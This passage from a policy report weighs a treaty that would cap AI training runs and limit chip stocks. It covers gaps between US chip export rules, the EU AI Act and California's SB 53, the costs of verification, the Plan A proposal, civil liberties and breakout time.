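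The whitelist doesn't cover runs below 10^22 FLOP, because nobody reviews them, and many past discoveries needed less compute than that. For these smaller runs, governments would have to keep track of researchers, interview them regularly, and protect whistleblowers. The restrictions would therefore depend partly on people's willingness to talk, which inspectors also need to find hidden chips and secret training runs.

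Barnett thinks it helps that few people can significantly advance the frontier, because a government that recruited several of them for a secret programme might find it hard to hide their absence. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and governments may not open classified programmes to foreign inspectors, even if those programmes involve no AI research. Some useful work would also be lost, because better training methods can make medical models cheaper as well as dangerous ones. The draft promises to target only dangerous research, but someone would have to decide which research is dangerous.

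Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas inspectors who find hidden chips can still seize them. This is a reason to start restricting research early, before the limits have lost much of their force, although the political case for doing so will be weakest then.

Restrictions on people would also lose much of their effect if AI systems could do the research themselves. A small team with a capable model would need few human experts, so there would be fewer people to track or interview. Inspectors would then have to monitor what existing models were doing, even on small clusters, and they couldn't learn that by counting chips or training operations.

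## Finding gaps between the two sets of rules

A developer may be able to defeat the purpose of both limits without breaking either. Rules on chips and rules on training describe the same project in different terms, and part of it may fall outside both descriptions. Because this requires no hidden chips or falsified records, better inspection would not prevent it.

Existing laws are a good place to look for such gaps because they already regulate chips and training separately. The United States controls exports of AI chips, while the European Union and California impose duties on developers of models trained with a lot of computation. The drafters of these laws had to choose a unit, a responsible party, an agency and a deadline, as treaty drafters would.

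### Chip law and training law today

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. It measures them by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 with either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so TPP avoids the ambiguity that affects limits in FLOP/s.

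On 15 January, BIS (2026) moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200, if the applicant meets certain conditions. Neither threshold depends on the size of the model that the buyer trains on the chips.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine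 the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

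| | US chip export rules | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | TPP of a chip or data centre | Total training FLOP, from 10^25 | Total training operations, from 10^26 |
| Who must comply | Whoever ships or transfers the chips | Whoever puts the model on the EU market | Whoever trains the model |
| Agency | BIS | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general |
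| Main deadline | Before the chips move | Two weeks after the total is reached or foreseen | At release, and after incidents |

### Following one project from purchase to release

An assessor can find the gaps by following one project from the purchase of its chips to the use of the finished model. At each step, the assessor asks which rule applies, who has to comply, which agency checks compliance, and when. If any of these questions has no answer at a step, there is a gap at that step.

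Suppose a company headquartered in China rents 5,000 H100s from a Malaysian data centre. At half their rated 16-bit speed, the chips would take about three months to complete a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Step | Chip rules before 19 November 2026 | Chip rules since then | Training rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Malaysian operator buys the chips | No licence | Licence | None |
| The Chinese company rents them | None | Licence | None |
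| The company trains the model | None | None beyond the rental | EU notification, if the model is meant for the EU market; too small for SB 53 |
| Its own staff use the model | None | None beyond the rental | Usually none |
| It sells access in Europe | None | The chips that serve customers count as rented capacity | Full EU duties |
| Another firm trains the model further | None | Depends on whose chips it uses | EU duties pass to that firm only if the change is large |

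Before 19 November, the company could have finished this project without getting a licence for the chips or reporting the training run, as long as it kept the model out of Europe. American officials would not have counted the chips as China's, because the chips were in Malaysia and belonged to someone else. European officials would have had no reason to hear of the run.

Timing can leave a gap even where both sets of rules apply. BIS decides on a licence before the chips ship, perhaps a year before anyone trains on them, while the Commission learns of a model only once its training is planned or under way. Unless the two agencies exchange files, neither can compare what a developer said when it obtained the chips with what it later did.

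### Chinese firms and rented chips

The gap in the second row is the clearest in current law, and it was open for years. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, traces it to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS repeated that view in 2014. So after the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022, Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries.

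Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries had needed a licence to buy chips abroad since November 2023 (Quartz, 2026). BIS (2026) restated the requirement in guidance dated 31 May and added that "bona fide operators" of data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the guidance did not define the phrase.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as well as the latest American models. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned chips and of using others remotely through a party in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS's enforcement staff then began listing the countries where Chinese firms rented chips. Renting was legal, and Stanciuc noted that BIS's authority over cloud contracts was uncertain because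 its powers had developed around physical goods. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend those powers.

In November, before the Senate had acted, BIS (2026) announced a new rule that it said was meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips has needed a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total.

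The licence still applies to moving chips, not to the rental contract, probably because of the doubts about BIS's authority. The rule therefore needs extra clauses for chips that have already arrived. One treats a later change of use as a new transfer, so an operator who starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence even if nobody moves a chip. Another gives data centres that already served such customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

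Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government considers diversion likely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) adds that overseas data centres serving companies in the embargoed countries must identify their end users. This identification rule may prove as useful as the licences because it creates a record of who is using the chips.

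### What the new rule leaves open

The threshold of 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. At half their rated 16-bit speed, that many chips perform 10^24 FLOP in a month and 10^25 in about ten months. A company could stay below the American threshold and still exceed MIRI's proposed cap, or the EU's threshold, by training for long enough. The rule's stated purpose, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to keep companies in countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI stands for "super intelligence"). But its threshold measures computing capacity, and nobody has to report how long a training run lasts.

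The threshold also applies to a data centre or a group of linked ones, not to everything a customer rents worldwide. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is unclear whether that covers separately owned sites that exchange updates every twenty minutes, as the participants in Covenant-72B did. The firm calls the threshold and how sites are added up key issues for public comment, which is open until 19 January 2027. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

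Data centres inside the United States are a larger omission. A chip sent from an American factory or warehouse to an American data centre is not an export, and Nanos and colleagues write that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American officials can inspect these sites far more easily than sites in Malaysia, so this gap is less dangerous to Washington than the old one. But it would be worse under a treaty that set a stock ceiling for each country, because the chips would count against the American ceiling while a Chinese company trained on them. Neither country's total would then reflect what China could train.

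The 90 days allowed for existing services also leave a temporary gap. In that time, 5,000 H100s could perform 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU threshold.

The overall effect of the rule is hard to estimate. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares America's installed computing power with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. In its scenario of strict enforcement, the American advantage in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. That scenario combines the limits on renting with a crackdown on smuggling and an end to H200 sales, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the limits on renting. By 2030, the advantage could be from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending mostly on how many chips China makes. American rules on renting don't limit that production.

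AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the article by Nanos and colleagues, suggests that Chinese developers may also adapt by training models on chips in China and running them for customers on chips abroad. Training, the most sensitive step, would then take place where American officials have the least access.

### Training after pre-training

Much of a modern model's ability comes from reinforcement learning after pre-training. If a law or treaty counted only pre-training, a developer could keep pre-training below the threshold and then do as much further training as it liked.

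As written, both existing training laws avoid this. The EU's total includes activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. But officials and developers can still disagree about which operations belong to the later stage.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer then uses some of them to adjust its parameters. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If the developer trains on one token in ten, every ten tokens take 20 operations per parameter to produce and 6 to train on, so adjusting the parameters accounts for only about 23% of the total. A developer that counted only the adjustments would record a 10^24 FLOP stage as 2.3 × 10^23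 FLOP. The attempts may even be produced on chips in another building, where the work looks like ordinary use of a finished model.

A stock ceiling helps here because it covers those chips no matter how their owner labels the work. It can't correct the count, but it limits how much uncounted work the developer can do.

Responsibility also becomes unclear when a second company continues the training. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, another company could add 9 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming responsible for evaluating the result. The original provider would remain responsible for a model that no longer behaves as it did. The rule is sensible for the thousands of firms that make small changes, but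 it also exempts large amounts of further training when the original model used a lot of computation. A treaty could avoid this problem by keeping a running total for each model, so that each new developer's count starts from the operations already used.

### Computation spent on running models

A run cap covers only training. A company operating 100,000 H100s at half their rated 16-bit speed could use 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year to run finished models. That is 1,600 times MIRI's cap, but only a stock ceiling would restrict this use.

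The danger from a model may depend on the number of working copies and how long each can reason, as well as on how the model was trained. A model trained just below the cap could do far more on a hundred thousand chips than on a hundred. If the stock ceiling failed, the run cap would give no protection against this larger-scale use, even if inspectors enforced the cap perfectly. An assessor should therefore treat large-scale use of permitted models as a separate risk that only the stock ceiling limits.

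If a model's outputs become training data for another model, the EU's definition of training computation includes the computation that produced them. But the developer may not know how it will use the outputs when it generates them, and logs of ordinary use may be gone by the time it decides. Keeping a record of any large set of outputs it stores would be more practical than trying to reconstruct the total computation later.

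### Research and military exemptions

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, and most development work before a product reaches the market. These exclusions make sense in a law about products, but in a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training they would exempt many of the runs that worry governments most.

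An exemption is especially harmful if it removes a site from both limits. Suppose a country's military chips don't count toward its stock ceiling and inspectors can't examine what those chips do. A military site with 50,000 H100s could then reach 10^24 FLOP in about eleven hours without breaking any rule. The treaty's own exemption would be a common cause of failure for both limits, and a government could invoke it just by reclassifying a building as military.

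Governments will probably insist on some secrecy about military work, but they can let inspectors count the chips without revealing what they are used for. The stock ceiling would then apply at military sites even though the run cap could not be enforced there. Research exemptions are easier to narrow, since a university could be exempt from reporting runs below a fixed number of operations and report larger ones like anyone else.

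The American rule has a different kind of exemption, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. These systems use the same chips as AI training. To check that a data centre qualifies, BIS would have to learn what its chips are used for, whereas the rest of the rule requires only a count of capacity and a list of customers. An exemption based on use therefore gives this chip control some of the weaknesses of a run cap.

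### Two agencies on the same ground

Besides leaving gaps, dividing the work between two agencies may lead them to shirk where their responsibilities overlap, as Sagan feared extra guards would. Suppose each agency would catch 90% of violations if it checked every case. If both did so independently, only 1% of violations would escape both. But if each checked a random half of the cases because it trusted the other to handle the rest, each would catch 45%, and about 30% would escape both, compared with 10% for a single agency that checked every case.

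The Megaspeed case shows how slowly divided responsibility can work, though perhaps for a different reason. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In a joint statement reported by ABC News, the Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce began investigating in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. A month later, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean police, and the Justice Department then took the lead. According to Rhodium Group, Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies until 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspections.

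Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce was late, so nobody seems to have assumed that another department had dealt with the matter. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to protect relations with China, and Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS. A treaty body could face the same conflict if the office that checks chips also wants to promote trade in them. Clear assignments would not resolve that conflict, but they would make it easier to see who was delaying. For each step in a project, one agency should have to check and report by a fixed date, and a second should confirm that the report arrived.

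### A single definition and joint reports

Drafters could close many of these gaps by using one set of definitions and requiring one report for each project. The developer would register the project when it obtained the chips, then add the total training compute, any later modifications and the release under the same registration number. If a developer reserved 5,000 H100s for three months, officials could work out that the run might reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP and ask for an explanation if the developer declared only a tenth of that.

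However, the same report could mislead both agencies. A chip missing from the shared definition would escape both limits, and if the developer falsely described a training project as a service for customers, both agencies would start from the same false description.

A single legal instrument can also fail for political reasons. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, combined worldwide chip licensing with a new control on the parameters of the most advanced closed models. It was the closest the United States has come to regulating chips and trained models under one rule. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, and the rule of November 2026 formally removed most of it, including the control on model parameters. The licence requirement for sales to Chinese-headquartered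 companies remained in force after the May 2025 decision because, as BIS explained in its guidance that month, it was older than the framework.

Drafters can get most of the benefit of joint reporting without merging the two limits. The agencies can share project numbers, units and deadlines while each keeps its own definition of what it regulates. Those definitions should deliberately overlap: the chip limit could cover any hardware above a certain performance, whatever its use, and the run cap could cover any training above a certain amount of compute, whatever the hardware. The treaty should also let governments suspend one limit without suspending the other. It should require an agency that grants an exemption to notify the other agency, which could then decide whether its own limit still applies.

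## Weighing the added protection against the added verification work

Shared definitions and project numbers cost little. Separate inspectors, devices and records cost much more, so governments need at least a rough idea of how much protection the separation would add.

### Three designs compared

The table compares three treaties: one with only a run cap, one that adds a chip limit but checks both limits with the same records and inspectors, and one that checks the two limits separately. The figures are only illustrative.

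| Design | Chance of escaping on declared chips | Chance of escaping on hidden chips | Chance for an informed violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run cap alone | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both limits, shared checks | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Both limits, separate checks | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A violator who knows the odds picks the route more likely to succeed, so only the larger figure in each row matters. On these numbers, adding a second limit barely helps if the two limits share checks, but it cuts the violator's chance of success to a quarter if the checks are separate.

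The figures for declared chips don't affect any of the three results. Lowering the violator's chance of success with declared chips from 0.08 to 0.02 gains nothing as long as the violator can switch to hidden chips and succeed 10% of the time. This suggests a fourth design that takes less work, with one joint team at declared sites and separate sources of evidence only for hidden chips. If it held the violator's chance of success to 0.08 with declared chips and 0.10 with hidden ones, it would do as well as full separation. It would probably do slightly worse, because some hidden chips start out in declared buildings and a joint team might miss their removal.

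The 0.10 for hidden chips is the most doubtful number in the table. A site that nobody finds escapes both limits, and two inspectorates won't find more sites than one if they search the same way. To lower the figure from 0.35, the second team would need its own informants, supplier records or intelligence.

Some of the improvement could come instead from a legal duty to declare large clusters, which would not restrict how many chips anyone owns. An undeclared building full of chips is legal under a run cap alone, and inspectors who find it still have to prove what the chips computed. A duty to declare would make the undeclared building itself a violation, as a cluster limit does. MIRI's cluster limit already works much like such a duty.

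### How many sites and inspectors

The number of sites depends heavily on how small a data centre the treaty covers. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimates how many data centres of each size existed worldwide, with 70% confidence intervals. The table adds a rough cost based on IAEA nuclear safeguards. The IAEA spends around €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards at about 1,300 facilities and other locations, or about €115,000 each.

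| Smallest site covered | Roughly equal to | Data centres worldwide | Yearly cost at the IAEA's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 100,000 H100s | 110–225 | €13–26 million |
| 10 megawatts | 10,000 H100s | 335–1,325 | €39–153 million |
| 0.1 megawatts | 100 H100s | 10,000–30,000 | €1.2–3.5 billion |

MIRI's limit of sixteen H100s is lower still. That many chips fit into two standard servers, which draw about 20 kilowatts by Pilz and Heim's figures, a fifth of the smallest size they counted.

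These counts overstate the work in one way, because only a small fraction of data centres contain large AI clusters. Inspectors could rule out many of the others by checking purchase records or visiting once. The counts are also three years old, and they may be less accurate for China because Pilz and Heim relied on public data that mainly covered the United States and Europe.

A more important difference from nuclear verification is that IAEA inspectors mostly visit and leave, while a treaty with a low run cap would need permanent monitoring, because a thousand H100s could exceed MIRI's cap in twelve days. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people. Covering the roughly 500 data centres that Pilz and Heim estimate to be above 10 megawatts would take 2,500 inspectors, nine times as many as the IAEA had in 2021. If each cost as much as the IAEA's safeguards spending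 per inspector, about €540,000 including laboratories and equipment, the total would be €1.3 billion a year.

Stationing inspectors permanently is cheap relative to the value of a large site. The typical new data centre that Pilz and Heim describe could hold about 16,000 H100s, worth at least $500 million, and five inspectors would cost about half a percent of that each year. At a site with 100 H100s, the same five inspectors would cost almost as much each year as the chips did to buy. No treaty body would permanently staff such small sites, so in practice a low threshold means either relying on devices or moving the chips elsewhere.

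The IAEA also does most of its inspections in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China accept its safeguards only voluntarily and on sites they choose. A compute agreement would have to start with these two countries, which have the least experience of compulsory foreign inspection. The IAEA's budget doesn't measure how hard it would be to persuade them to accept such inspection.

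### Equipment and secrets

The cost of equipment depends on what inspectors want to measure. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on the much faster links inside the building are harder, and he expects inspectors to introduce them in phases.

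A fuller system would cost more. Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), would put nearly all AI chips under joint American and Chinese monitoring. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2040*, write that this would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If companies spent $500 billion a year on construction and chips, the extra cost would be $0.5–5 billion a year, which is much more than the IAEA spends but a small share of the investment.

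Companies and armed forces would probably worry more about exposing secrets than about paying fees. The Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists a trade-off between transparency and security among the main challenges of verifying an AI agreement. The evidence that would best prove compliance with a run cap includes the code, the data and the model, which are also what a rival would most like to steal. A chip count reveals much less, although the location and size of a military data centre can be sensitive too.

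Pilz and Heim estimate that about 40% of data centres are shared facilities, where one company runs the building and others own the machines. This also complicates verification, because inspectors who enter to check one tenant's chips may need permission from the other tenants.

Separate teams would bring more foreign inspectors into each site, but each inspector could see less. The chip counters would not need to read any code, and the people who check training runs would not need to know where a country keeps its other chips. Using separate teams would require more staff than using one team with access to everything, but it may expose fewer secrets.

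Koopmanschap and Barten do not study legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, but they warn that these may stop an agreement before any technical limit does. That seems likely, especially for the run cap.

### False alarms and unused chips

Suppose a monitoring system wrongly flags 1% of sites each day. With 500 sites, that makes five false alarms a day, or about 1,800 a year. If either system could trigger an investigation, adding a second, independent system with the same error rate would bring the total to about ten a day.

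The treaty body could instead investigate only when both systems raise an alarm at the same site. False alarms would drop to one every twenty days. But if each system catches 90% of real violations, requiring both alarms would catch only 81%, fewer than either system alone. Investigating when either system raises an alarm would catch 99%. The two limits back each other up only if inspectors act on a warning from just one of them, so the extra false alarms are unavoidable. Most investigations would have to cause little disruption, perhaps a request for records, because switching off a site also stops its permitted work.

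A stock ceiling can waste far more computing power than any inspection would. If it forced owners to retire a tenth of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, they would lose equipment worth over $60 billion at the H100's mid-2025 price. Newer chips cost less for the same capacity, so the actual loss would be lower, but still far above the cost of inspectors. A cluster limit avoids most of this loss because owners can keep using their chips in declared facilities.

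| Cost | Does it double if the two limits have separate checks? |
|---|---|
| Watching chip factories | No, both teams can use the same data, though an error would mislead both |
| Searching for hidden sites | Only if the second team searches in its own way, which is the main reason to separate them |
| Inspectors at declared sites | Almost |
| Sensors, seals and cameras | Partly, since each limit mostly needs different devices anyway |
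| Attacking the equipment to test it | Nearly, because there are two systems to test and also their combination |
| False alarms | Yes, if either team can start an investigation |
| Exposure of secrets | More people enter, but each sees less |
| Chips left unused | No, this depends on the ceiling and not on who checks it |

### When the second limit stops being worth its cost

Assume that a second, separate team costs €1.3 billion a year, the price of one extra round-the-clock post at 500 sites, or €13 billion over ten years. Assume also a 10% chance that someone attempts a forbidden run in that time, and €1 trillion of damage if the attempt succeeds. (The last two figures are only illustrative.) If h is the violator's chance of escaping on hidden chips under separate checks, the benefit compared with a run cap alone is

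0.1 × €1,000 billion × (0.40 − h)

| Chance of escape on hidden chips (h) | Damage avoided over ten years | After paying for the second team |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | €30 billion | €17 billion gain |
| 0.20 | €20 billion | €7 billion gain |
| 0.27 | €13 billion | Break-even |
| 0.35 | €5 billion | €8 billion loss |

The second limit stops being worth its cost once more than 27% of attempts using hidden chips would still succeed. It would therefore pay for itself if the new team found many hidden sites rather than mostly repeating checks at known ones. Adding a chip limit with shared checks avoids only €5 billion of damage, so it must cost less than €500 million a year to be worthwhile.

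The assumed damage from a forbidden training run affects this comparison more than any other number. MIRI's drafters think such a run could lead to human extinction, and on that view almost any reduction in risk justifies spending a few billion euros. But inspectors, political goodwill and access to military sites would still be scarce, so a government with that view should ask whether another use of the same access would reduce the risk more.

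### The case for one well-verified limit

One alternative is to monitor how companies use their chips without limiting how many they hold. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose this for slowing AI development in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, although they also helped write Plan A. Each company would log every job, including its chip-hours, code and data, and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, of what share of its computing went into making AI more capable. An outside auditor would check the figures. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers then takes up 51%.

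Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. That may be good enough for a rule about shares, but it is a large error for a fixed cap, because 6% of a million H100s could perform 10^24 operations in less than ten hours, even with 16-bit arithmetic.

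One of the most worrying attacks is external compute, meaning work done on chips outside the company's own accounts. A run cap without a chip limit has the same problem, because the logs can't show whether there are other chips.

Advocates of a single limit can answer that a second check doesn't require a second limit. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing. Such monitoring needs no permission from the other side and gives foreign inspectors no access to secrets. It would also target hidden sites, where the three-design comparison suggests extra effort would help most. But agencies may be unwilling to show their evidence, and other governments may not believe it.

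Money saved on the chip limit could also go into checking training runs more closely. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that verifying only totals, such as a model's training FLOP, would probably not be enough. Inspectors might also need to check what the runs contained, and random sampling could keep that affordable.

Governments could instead keep only the chip limit. It would expose fewer secrets and would still have an effect if a country quit the agreement. But it would have to be extremely low, since declared data centres could then legally train anything. If governments keep only one limit, a training limit looks better, combined with a duty to declare clusters and with independent intelligence about hidden ones.

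### Gathering the chips or letting their number grow

Scher and colleagues propose keeping existing chips but gathering them in monitored facilities. MIRI's proposal is the only one of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared that includes this step. Gathering the chips reduces the number of sites and lets inspectors cut the power to every chip in a building from one place. Owners of small clusters would have to move their machines or give them up, which is probably a smaller burden than having an inspector at every small site.

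Plan A allows much more computing. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the old ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. They then raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities step by step. The AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance.

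The argument for letting computing capacity grow is that safety work needs it too, and that developers with computing power to spare could choose safer but less efficient training methods. Inspectors can also guard extra chips, whereas better algorithms can leak to a secret project.

*Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. It also reports that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Monitoring equipment for the known sites would take one or two years to prepare.

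The same 1.5% would badly undermine MIRI's run cap. It comes to about 300,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and those 300,000 together could reach 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and 10^27 in 39 days. The two groups differ partly because they are worried about different risks. In Plan A, the monitored projects keep advancing with far more chips, so a small secret project falls behind. Under MIRI's halt, nobody else is advancing, so a secret project of the same size could take the lead.

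Growth makes the inspectors' task harder in another way. If the world's stock reached 200 million H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to account for 99.85% of it, instead of 98.5%, to guarantee that no more than 300,000 remained hidden.

Alexander also treats delay as a risk in itself, because agreements tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A estimates that a deal like the one it proposes has about an even chance of breaking down or seriously weakening in its first ten years. If that estimate is right, a comparison that considers only secret cheating omits a large part of the risk.

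### Civil liberties

Several critics of Plan A called its chip rules a "global panopticon". In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander replies that the rules apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centres. He compares them with American controls on addictive medicines, under which manufacturers and pharmacies register and accept inspections, patients and doctors put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, and hardly anyone else notices. He guesses that the rules would move the chip industry from about the average level of regulation for an American industry to the most heavily regulated 5%.

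Laptops and phones would stay outside the system. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. If production of consumer devices were on track to double, governments might tax the devices or require them to use chips that can't train AI.

Alexander concedes a more serious drawback. After 2030, Plan A would ban training new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. To keep power from concentrating, it would also require companies to publish their research, so that others could build comparable models. He worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without the publication requirement. The plan also aims to equip chips with software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time, and a government could misuse that power against a company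 or country it disliked.

His reply works well for a treaty aimed at large data centres but is less convincing for MIRI's thresholds. A small company or a wealthy individual can afford sixteen H100s, and a limit lowered to keep pace with better training methods would soon cover single chips. Enforcing the draft's restrictions on research would also mean monitoring what people study, which goes well beyond auditing factories.

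The two limits also intrude on privacy in different ways. A chip limit requires records of who owns hardware, like those governments already keep for cars and aircraft, while a run cap requires knowing what people compute. Re-running work to check compliance with the cap could expose customers' conversations with AI systems. Having separate agencies keep the two sets of records would also help protect privacy, because neither could combine them without asking the other.

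### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state that openly quits an agreement would need to finish a forbidden training run. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same idea. Its negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year, rather than two or three months, to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb, so that other governments would have time to react.

For a training run,

breakout time = preparation time + FLOP needed ÷ (chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

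The table leaves out preparation and assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half the H100's rated speed. It uses totals above MIRI's cap of 10^24 because a country that has quit the agreement no longer has a reason to stay under it.

| H100-equivalents in the country | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Time to 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 1 million | 12 days | 117 days |
| 10 million | 28 hours | 12 days |

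A stock ceiling that cuts a country's chips tenfold makes a training run take ten times as long, even after the country leaves the agreement and the run cap no longer has any force. This protection doesn't depend on catching violations. None of the scores in the three-design comparison include this benefit, since they cover only secret violations.

A chip limit adds little protection if it sets no national total. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Under MIRI's draft, China could keep them all in declared facilities. If it quit the agreement and used them together, it could reach 10^27 FLOP in about six days. China would have to give up 95% of the chips to lengthen that to 117 days. The draft's production limits would at least stop the total from growing, and other governments would know where the chips were.

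Plan A deliberately makes this problem worse by letting the permitted stock keep growing. Its safeguard is what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". In the scenario, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China builds its own in Canada. Neither could defend its chips there for long, so each would destroy its own before the other could seize them. Both countries would then fall back on smaller stocks agreed in advance. If a country with 20 million H100-equivalents lost 99% of them, the remaining 200,000 would take 58 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, compared with 14 hours for the full stock.

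That would be a large gain, but only if the destruction worked during the crisis that ended the deal. A leader might hesitate to destroy chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars, or might order the guards to hold out. A stock ceiling needs no such decision, because the chips were never there. But countries have to accept less computing power for as long as the agreement lasts.

Better training methods shorten breakout time under either approach. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, a breakout time of 117 days becomes 39 days after one year and 13 after two. To preserve the warning time, the ceiling would have to fall at the same rate and include military chips, which a government planning to quit would be most likely to use.
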